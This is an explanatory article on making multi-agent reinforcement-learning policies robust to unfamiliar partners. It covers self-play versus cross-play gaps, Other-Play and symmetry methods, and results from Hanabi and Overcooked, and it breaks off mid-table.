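# Cross-play and league training: making multi-agent policies robust to new partners and opponents

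## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a part of machine learning, several artificial agents learn to act in a shared setting. Agents that practise only with each other pick up habits that work only within that group, so their performance drops, sometimes to nothing, when a partner or opponent changes. Cross-play and league training both address this problem. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs to test how well an agent's skill carries over to unfamiliar partners or opponents, and some also use these pairings in training. League training, which comes from competitive games, trains an agent against a growing collection of current and past opponents.

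In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and in practice is usually a neural network. A game is cooperative if all players receive one shared reward, and a two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss. Many games also involve partial observation, meaning that each player sees only part of the situation and must choose actions using its own past observations and actions. The usual formal model of a cooperative game with partial observation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which specifies the states, each player's actions and observations, the probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function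 for the team.

The standard way to train such agents is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with a fixed set of partners that learn alongside it. The team's expected score is $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ when the first player follows policy $\pi_1$ and the second follows $\pi_2$. Cooperative self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes $J$. A best response to a partner or opponent is a policy that scores as high as possible with or against it. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no player gains by changing policy alone. If self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

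Finding an equilibrium is a strong result in a two-player zero-sum game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) explains that such a game may have many equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so players lose nothing by following different ones. Any equilibrium policy therefore guarantees a minimum expected payoff against every opponent. Cooperative games lack this guarantee. Two players may each follow their part of an optimal plan and still do badly together if their plans are different.

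### A game with two best answers

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two players each choose one of three actions simultaneously, without talking, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
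| **Play 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair gets the maximum score of 2 if both players always choose the first action or both always choose the second. If a player from a pair that settled on the first action is matched with one from a pair that settled on the second, each does what it learned and the team scores −2, the worst result in the table. The rules favour neither action, so over many training runs about half the pairs will settle on each. Two agents drawn at random from that population will choose the same action half the time, for an average score of 0.

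The third action gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does. It is the best response to the mixed population, because actions 1 and 2 each average 0 against a partner equally likely to play either. But an algorithm that selects policies only by their score with copies of themselves will not choose it, because two copies that both play action 1, or both play action 2, score 2.

Researchers record this kind of failure in a cross-play matrix. They run one training program $S$ times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and then let every resulting agent play with every other. The entry $X_{ij}$ is the average score with the agent from run $i$ in the first seat and the agent from run $j$ in the second. Self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed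 Cross-Play Enough?*, slightly simplified, the two averages are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} X_{ii}, \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} X_{ij},$$

and the difference $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$ is the self-play/cross-play gap. For the population that splits between the first two actions the gap is 2 − 0 = 2. For agents that always play the third it is 1 − 1 = 0. A small gap is no achievement on its own, because agents that never do anything useful have no gap either; the cross-play average has to be high as well.

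When the rows of such a matrix are sorted by the action each agent settled on, compatible agents form square blocks of high scores. Each block reflects a convention, a way of acting that works only because the partner acts on the same understanding. *ConventionPlay* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining a convention as a set of policies that score well together. A policy can belong to several sets if it adapts to its partner, and some conventions lead to much higher scores than others.

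### Hanabi

Most research on coordinating with strangers has used Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 in each colour. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

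On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies every card of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand, and uses one of the eight information tokens the team starts with. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a played card does not continue its stack. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is lost, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules it scores zero if it lost all its lives.

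Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, far too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate uses a hint to point out one red card without giving its rank, the most likely reason is that the card can be played now. Experienced players also use moves such as the "finesse", in which a single hint gets two people to play a card each.

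Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a benchmark and tested the learning agents of the day on it. Their main learner, an actor-critic agent (one network output chooses actions while another estimates how well the game is going), trained for more than 20 billion steps and averaged 22.73 points in two-player self-play. A second agent, Rainbow, trained for 100 million steps and averaged 20.64. These were respectable scores, but neither matched SmartBot, the best hand-written program for two players, which averaged 22.99.

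The researchers then took ten of the best actor-critic agents from 50 independent runs, added the best Rainbow agent, and had each play 1,000 games with every other. Every agent scored 20 or more when playing with copies of itself. Scores fell steeply when different agents were paired, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner but themselves. The test left out SmartBot because it had crashed in early trials with the trained agents, which made moves that its rules assume nobody would make.

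Some of that severity comes from the scoring. A team tends to lose a life when a player misreads a hint, and a team that loses three lives scores zero, regardless of the cards it has already played. Bard and colleagues observed that this rule matters much more among strangers than in self-play. Rainbow agents avoided the collapse because separate runs learned nearly the same strategy, mostly hinting ranks to mark the newest card as playable. The researchers suspect that few strategies were available to this design because its memory holds only the last action. The problem persisted with stronger learners. A year later, Hu and colleagues trained agents that averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

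### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the other standard test, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. If both cooks try to move into the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Both cooks can see the whole kitchen.

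The original version has five kitchens, which recur throughout the literature. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring is a loop that the cooks must travel without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates the cooks, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

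Carroll and colleagues studied how agents trained without human partners would perform with one. They recorded about 16 games per kitchen layout between pairs of people and trained a network to imitate them, then used it as a proxy for a human partner. They trained other agents by self-play and by population-based training, in which a group of agents learns together and the program periodically replaces the worst members with altered copies of the best. Both types of agent did very well when paired with their own kind, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. The proxy's clumsiness explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the proxy scored far higher with it.

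Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The self-play agents again scored below an agent that had trained with a model of human play. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learn an agent's habits during the game and adapt to them, which the proxy cannot do.

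In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so one would stand waiting for a soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they travelled a given stretch in only one direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until the human gave in. In Cramped Room, they delivered soup by one path even when a person was standing in it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call such agents "brittle and stubborn" collaborators. They explain that training a whole group together had not helped because, when the reward is shared, members gain by playing alike, so the group ends up with little more variety than a single self-play agent.

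### Where the failures come from

Low cross-play scores can have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between poor training, policies that fail in unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions.

Training often goes badly in cooperative games. Of the 50 two-player Hanabi runs that Bard and colleagues plotted, roughly a third were stuck below 15 points. One way agents get stuck is that nobody signals and nobody pays attention to signals. This is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who starts signalling alone is ignored, and a player who starts paying attention alone learns nothing useful. An algorithm that explores by varying one action at a time has trouble escaping, because a new signal helps only if the partner also changes how it interprets that signal. But agents from these failed runs also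 score poorly with the partners they trained with, so the runs account for little of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

Arbitrary symmetry breaking accounts for more of these failures. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In the three-action game, one can swap the first two actions; in Hanabi, one can permute the five colours, which gives 120 relabellings. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two people meeting head-on, who can pass each other on the left or the right as long as both do the same. Agents that train together settle on one option early, but agents trained separately often settle on different ones. More skill doesn't help, because nothing in the game makes one option better than the other. In a game with ten independent choices like this, two training runs will agree on all of them about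 once in a thousand times.

When players need to exchange information, agents trained together can develop private signals. One of Bard and colleagues' Hanabi agents used colour hints to tell its teammate that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the colour of the hint to indicate which card to play. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and a partner that read the same hint as "play your second". Some private signals don't depend on a symmetry. For example, two agents might agree that any colour hint means "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours doesn't change that code, and a new partner still wouldn't understand it.

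The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. People depend on conventions too, as Fukushima and Puphal (2026) show in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. For every card played, they computed the exact chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and compared it with how often plays failed. In 425 games between people on a Hanabi website, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. For agents trained to take hints literally, the gap was under 2 points, and for agents trained to read progressively more into hints, it was up to 22. A partner who merely tends to hint playable cards also widens the gap, so it doesn't measure conventions alone. Still, the gap was larger for people than for any of the machines tested.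 Players on that site publish and teach their system, which gives them a common source of conventions that separately trained agents lack.

Conventions are also hard to remove one at a time. Bard and colleagues point out that the meaning of a signal depends on every other situation in which a player would send it, so the code works only as a whole. Fukushima and Puphal tested something close to this by forbidding agents to play a card in situations where conventions seemed to matter most. Forbidding plays in one such situation lowered the score little more than forbidding the same number of plays at random, because some of the plays reappeared in other situations. Forbidding them in several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from the separate bans added up to only 0.77.

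Agents can also fail with new partners on tasks that require no prior agreement. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other. Bob sees only the bulb, but he could use this rule to guess the pet correctly with any Alice. Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

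Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from unusual starting states. To collect these states, they had the agents play with one another and saved every tenth state. They then started later training episodes from the saved states, and repeated the whole process ten times. The agents played together only to generate states, and none trained with another agent's policy.

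| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap with added starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

They conclude that the gap comes largely from poor coverage of the possible states and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. This is hard to dispute for Forced Coordination, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so coverage does not fully explain the gap there. The added states also came from games between different agents, so each learner practised in some of the positions that the others' habits lead to, even though it never played with them.

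Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely. They had tested a planning program that works out a new joint plan at every step, so an unfamiliar position should not hurt its play. Its score with the human proxy still fell sharply, apparently because it planned for a partner that moves at full speed, and people are slower. The later experiment does not overturn their conclusion, since it paired agents only with other agents. Gessler and colleagues also tried the agents that Carroll's team had put online. Those agents stalled once a human left plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room, where Gessler's own separately trained agents had worked together almost perfectly.

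A new version of the game was designed as a test that agents cannot pass through coverage alone. Cooks see only nearby squares, and only one of them can see which recipe to cook. That cook can press a button to reveal the recipe, but pressing it incurs a penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by using a code, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest such kitchen, they averaged 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play. With added starting states, they averaged 156 and −17, so private signals cause most of the drop in this kitchen.

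The less a new partner plays like an agent's training partner, the worse the pair tends to score. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained 30 Hanabi agents with three algorithms and tested all 900 pairings over 10,000 games each. For every pairing, they estimated how often the agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new partner. Scores rose almost linearly with that frequency (correlations between 0.874 and 0.905).

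On some tasks, agents do almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own. Gessler and colleagues attribute the good results in the Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens to the small number of high-scoring strategies there, which leads separate runs to find the same one. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar outcome in simulated traffic. Agents from five independent runs succeeded about as often, and drove about as realistically, among agents from other runs as among copies of themselves.

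### Partners and opponents

Much of this trouble is specific to shared rewards, because a partner's mistake lowers the agent's reward, whereas an opponent's mistake raises it. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small games in which an agent expects a human to choose well. In the competitive game, the agent takes the branch that would leave it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human errs and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, it takes the branch worth 8 if both play well, but the human errs and the team gets 1, the worst possible outcome. The loss from a partner's mistake is larger when the agent has not allowed for it.

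Self-play also teaches different things in zero-sum and shared-reward games. In a zero-sum game, the learner earns reward by exploiting a weakness in its opponent. The opposing copy keeps losing until training fixes the weakness, which makes the policy more robust. When the reward is shared, a partner's weakness lowers both players' reward, so the learner does best by avoiding situations where it comes up. Nothing then forces either copy to fix the weakness or learn to work around it. This is probably why the bottom pot in Asymmetric Advantages is neglected: once both copies can do the task using only the top pot, a failed attempt to use the bottom one only lowers the score.

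Competitive self-play may never reach the equilibrium policy, which is the one with the guaranteed minimum. As in rock-paper-scissors, a policy can learn to beat its latest copy, forget how to beat an older one, and eventually return to where it started. To avoid such cycles, according to Strouse and colleagues, competitive methods such as fictitious self-play include checkpoints, which are frozen copies saved during training, among the opponents. With more than two players, even an equilibrium policy loses this guarantee, because how well it does again depends on what all the other players do.

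### Two versions of the problem

Researchers have posed the cooperative problem in two ways, of which ad hoc teamwork is the older. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken introduced it in 2005, and Peter Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as designing agents that "can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination". The teammates can come from any source and need not have been designed to work with strangers. The agent usually learns about them as it plays, for instance by updating an estimate of which of several known types it has met. The ad hoc test that Bard and colleagues recommended for Hanabi also lets the agent study ten games played by its future teammates beforehand.

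Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020 with a narrower question. Suppose several firms build self-driving cars that will have to deal with each other in traffic. Which learning algorithm should the firms choose if they can agree on the algorithm in advance, but not on the policies it produces? Each agent's partner comes from an independent run of the same algorithm, and the agents meet once, with fixed policies and no practice games. The measure of success is therefore the average cross-play score between training runs. Researchers use the terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Strouse and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, and researchers often use "zero-shot coordination" for studies with human partners, even though the agent's training algorithm did not produce those partners.

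In the three-action game, the best choice can differ between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. Under zero-shot coordination, the right choice is the third action, because each designer can see that the first two are indistinguishable and that only the third is safe. Both players then receive 1. If the players meet for many rounds, an ad hoc teammate can do better by watching which action its partner repeats and choosing the same one, for a payoff of 2.

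## Other-Play: training against relabelled copies of oneself

Other-Play changes self-play to keep agents from relying on choices that a stranger could just as well have made differently. Hu and colleagues proposed it along with zero-shot coordination, as the algorithm that independent designers should agree on. During training, an agent plays with a copy of itself that sees the game under a random relabelling. In the three-action game, an agent that always plays the first action is then paired with a copy that plays the first action half the time and the second otherwise, so they score 0 on average. The third action scores 1 under every relabelling, so training now selects it.

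### The lever game

In the standard illustration, two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they receive the points written on it, and otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers are worth 1 point, the players can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1.

Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 instead. The other nine still look alike, so two players choosing among them match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. But both players can pick out the odd lever, and if both choose it they score 0.9. Self-play doesn't find this answer, because two copies that train together can settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1. Hu and colleagues trained self-play and Other-Play agents with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with anyone else, while the Other-Play agents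 scored 0.9 with both training partners and new ones.

Unlike the safe action in the three-action game, the odd lever earns a reward only if the partner pulls it too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a best response to a population of self-play agents would choose among the nine levers with a reward of 1. Pulling the odd lever makes sense only if the other designer reasons the same way.

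### The objective and the proof

Formally, a symmetry $\phi$ is a one-to-one relabelling that satisfies, for all states $s$ and $s'$, joint actions $a$, observations $o$ and players $i$,

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$
$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$
$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of the next state, $R$ the reward and $O$ the probability of what player $i$ observes. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, one can mirror the room from left to right, as long as one also swaps the robot's "left" and "right" moves.

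A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\tau$ is a player's history of observations and actions, the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ satisfies

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau).$$

A relabelled policy does in the relabelled situation what the original policy does in the original one. For example, if a Hanabi policy hints red to mean "discard your first card", one of its relabelled versions hints blue to mean the same thing.

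Where self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, Other-Play relabels the partner at random and maximizes the average:

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \,\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all the game's symmetries and each is equally likely.

This formula relabels only one player, but Hu and colleagues prove that it gives the same score as relabelling both players independently. The proof uses two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, because the game is the same under the new labels. And combining every symmetry in $\Phi$ with one fixed symmetry gives the whole set $\Phi$ again, in a different order. Therefore

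$$\begin{aligned}
J_{OP}(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\, J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2))) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= J(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from the first fact, with a random $\phi_1$ for both players. The third line follows from the second fact. Whatever $\phi_1$ is, $\phi_1(\phi_2)$ is equally likely to be any symmetry, so we can replace it with an independent random choice. In the last line, $\pi^i_\Phi$ is the uniform mixture of all relabelled versions of player $i$'s policy. A player following this mixture draws one version before the game and keeps it to the end.

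In the lever game, relabelling turns "always pull lever 1" into a uniform choice among nine levers, which has an expected return of 0.11. "Always pull the odd lever" stays the same under every symmetry and returns 0.9.

### Why both designers should choose it

Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is the best learning rule for two designers to share. They define a meta-equilibrium as a choice of learning rule for each designer such that neither can raise the expected score by switching unilaterally. If nothing distinguishes symmetric options, a learning rule must be as likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy as the policy itself. Two designers who share such a rule therefore get, on average, the score of two independently and randomly relabelled copies of a policy, and Other-Play picks the policy for which that score is highest.

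The argument assumes that both designers know the game's symmetries and share no labels, but people often share labels. Many people can name the same place to meet a friend they have lost in New York City, because it stands out for reasons outside the problem itself. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point. Other-Play rules out focal points by design, which suits firms that share only the rules of the game but removes a useful way to coordinate when the partner is a person. The proof also assumes that the objective has only one best policy, which is false for some games.

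### Results in Hanabi

Other-Play needs only a small change to an existing self-play program. At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate random symmetry for each agent. In Hanabi, each symmetry is one of the 120 colour permutations. The program translates everything each agent observes into that agent's labels, and translates the agent's actions back.

The two agents must have different permutations. If both saw red as blue, a code in which a blue hint means "discard your first card" would still work. With different permutations, a hint that one agent sends as blue may reach the other as green, so the code fails. The hint's literal meaning still holds, because the partner's permutation changes the colours of the hinted cards and the stacks in the same way.

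Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning algorithm for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained SAD with and without Other-Play, and with and without the auxiliary task. For each of these four combinations, they trained 12 models, using four network architectures with three random seeds each. Every pair of models from the same combination played 10,000 games.

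| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered its self-play score. But the auxiliary task, which uses no symmetries, raised the cross-play score slightly more on its own. Hu and colleagues think it helps because it encourages agents to act on the literal information in hints. Adding Other-Play to agents trained with the auxiliary task raised the cross-play score by another 4.4 points, or 1.4 excluding the worst model in each group.

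Architecture also affected how well agents trained with SAD and Other-Play worked together. Agents with the smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while those with larger networks learned more varied strategies and scored lower with each other. One of these agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that no colour permutation can disrupt.

### Playing with people

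Agents trained by one algorithm may agree with each other and still play poorly with people. To test Other-Play with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the Other-Play agent that had the best cross-play score and one with a published self-play agent, in random order. The players knew nothing about either agent. Since some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

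Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent. Over the 20 decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15, tied on two and scored lower on three ($p = 0.004$). Teams lost all their lives, and so the game, in nine of the 20 games with the Other-Play agent and 17 of the 20 with the self-play agent. Those games would have scored zero under the published rules, but teams kept their points in this test, so the averages are not comparable with the table above.

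The self-play agent scored well by the usual measure, averaging 20.99 with agents from other runs that differed only in their random seed. That is close to the best Other-Play result, yet the agent still did badly with people. A high cross-play score among one algorithm's agents was therefore not enough to predict success with humans, although Hu and colleagues consider it necessary.

The result with people was narrowly the best on record at the time. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best hand-written agent had averaged 15 with human partners, and people still regarded hand-written agents as better teammates. In a much larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played four games with each of two Hanabi agents and rated them. The ratings for the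 Other-Play agent with the auxiliary task were part of the evidence against the assumption that people prefer agents with higher cross-play scores.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-Play trains an agent on many relabelled versions of a game, and the agent must learn that they are equivalent. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this doesn't guarantee that the agent treats them alike. They want the policy to be equivariant, meaning that relabelling the agent's observations changes its action in exactly the corresponding way.

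Their method turns any network $\psi$ into an equivariant one by averaging:

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\, \psi(L_g x).$$

For each relabelling $g$ in a group $G$, the program relabels the input ($L_g$), runs the network, and translates the output back to the original labels ($K_g^{-1}$), then averages the results over all $g$. The relabellings must form a group, so that combining any two gives another in the set. The number of symmetries grows factorially, so using all of them soon takes too much computation. The researchers therefore used groups of 5 or 10 of Hanabi's 120 colour permutations.

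The averaging needs no training, so Muglich and colleagues could apply it to finished agents, including the 12 that Hu's team had trained with SAD and Other-Play. This table gives the cross-play results for the group of 10.

| Agents | Score before | Score after | Games lost before | Games lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
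| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

Independent Q-learning is a basic self-play method, and off-belief learning is a later approach that prevents arbitrary conventions without using symmetries. Averaging leaves an equivariant network unchanged, so the improvement in the Other-Play agents shows that they had not fully learned the symmetry. But averaging closed only about one point of the nearly nine-point gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. Either the other 110 permutations matter a great deal, or most of the remaining gap has another cause.

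The researchers also trained new agents with random relabellings from the small groups and averaged them afterwards. With the group of 10, these agents scored 16.08 and lost 19.7% of their games, although they had trained on far fewer permutations than the original Other-Play agents. Equivariance does not guarantee good play, since a completely random policy is also equivariant. If a network behaves very differently under each relabelling, averaging pushes it towards random play, which may be why the larger group helped SAD no more than the smaller one.

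### When several best answers remain

The more basic problem is that Other-Play can have several best policies that don't work together. To examine this, Treutlein and colleagues formalized the assumption of "no shared labels". In their label-free coordination game, each designer receives a randomly relabelled version of the same problem, trains a team on it and contributes one player. These players are then scored on how well they do together in the original problem. Treutlein and colleagues use more general symmetries than Hu and colleagues, because theirs can also swap the players.

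Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 point if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. No symmetry-respecting policy can do better than guess in the first round. If the players match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their lever or both switching. If they don't match, they can only guess again. Either plan scores, on average, 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and both plans maximize the Other-Play objective.

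When a player who repeats meets one who switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. Of 320 policies that Treutlein and colleagues trained with Other-Play, 51% repeated and 49% switched. Policies from separate runs scored an average of −0.03 together, no better than guessing in both rounds. Relabelling can't help, because the labels stay fixed for the whole game and "repeat" means the same thing under any labels.

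The problem depends on the details of the game. With ten levers, players who match can only repeat their choice, since they have no way to agree on which of the other nine to switch to. A comparable case in Hanabi is the code in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such conflicts, and not just imperfect training, may explain why the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play scored so much lower in cross-play than in self-play.

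Their remedy is for every designer to break ties in the same way. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores them with a neural network that has random weights, and keeps the policy with the highest score. All designers create this network from the same seed. To make the scores independent of labels, the program first rewrites each recorded game so that the first action to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. It then averages the network's output over many games.

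With four candidate policies per designer, the average score in the two-lever game rose from −0.03 to 0.48, and with eight it reached the optimum of 0.50. In a three-round game where the players have different roles, Other-Play policies assign one player to change levers after a mismatch, but which player that is varies between separate runs. Choosing among 32 candidates raised the score in this game from 0.90 to 1.97, just short of the maximum of 2.

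Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free game, but argue that this counts against using the game to define zero-shot coordination. Designers who share a random seed have coordinated in advance on something arbitrary, which the problem was supposed to rule out. The results also look arbitrary, because only 4 of 20 seeds favoured repeating a successful choice, the plan the researchers consider sensible. In the three-round game, they would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch, but that policy scores lower, so no optimal algorithm learns it.

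They propose that designers should share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Ordinary Other-Play seems to meet this stricter standard in at least one card game, Yokai. Wolski and colleagues found that pairs of agents from the same implementation scored almost the same there (4.89 points) as pairs from different implementations (4.85).

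Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study a game in which two players must privately pick the same one of five cards. Other-Play removes habits such as "always pick green" but gives the players nothing to replace them with, whereas players in the two-lever game can use the first round to break the symmetry. The researchers therefore let each agent see which part of the scene its partner's network is attending to, and train it to direct its own attention to the objects its partner will attend to next. These agents had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two harder tests, including one kitchen from the newer version of Overcooked. The method adds a communication channel to the game, so it helps only with partners that reveal their attention in the same form.

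### Learning the symmetries

Other-Play also requires someone to list the symmetries before training, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but harder elsewhere. Gessler and colleagues applied the method to Overcooked by swapping the two recipe ingredients. They note that no single list covers the whole game, since "up" and "down" may be interchangeable in one kitchen but not in another. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) offered an early response with Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, an algorithm designed to find the symmetries step by step in a communication task where some signals are penalised more than others and some messages are more common.

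Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, replace the list with symmetries an agent can learn by playing. These symmetries must turn every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one, but they don't have to preserve the rules of the game. They include all the ordinary symmetries and usually more. For example, if two matching choices lead to the same total reward by different routes, swapping them turns one good convention into another, but it isn't an ordinary symmetry because it changes what happens in the game.

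The definition covers only policies that choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the expected future reward from that action and $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. Such policies sometimes take poor actions and reach situations that optimal play never does, so their behaviour there affects their expected reward. Without this restriction, a transformation could make the policy play badly in all of those situations and still satisfy the definition.

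For Hanabi, each agent's training program goes through these steps:

1. It trains six policies by self-play and freezes them.
2. It picks a pair of actions to swap, and trains a network to transform the observations so that the altered policies still score well. Extra terms in the objective favour transformations that undo themselves when applied twice and that combine well with others.
3. It repeats this for 64 randomly chosen swaps and keeps the 11 transformations that best preserve the score.
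4. It runs Other-Play with those transformations instead of the colour permutations, trains five policies and keeps the best.

Muglich and colleagues compared five such agents with five trained by ordinary self-play and five trained by Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations. All three groups used the same algorithm, independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps.

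| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| IPPO + Other-Play, 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
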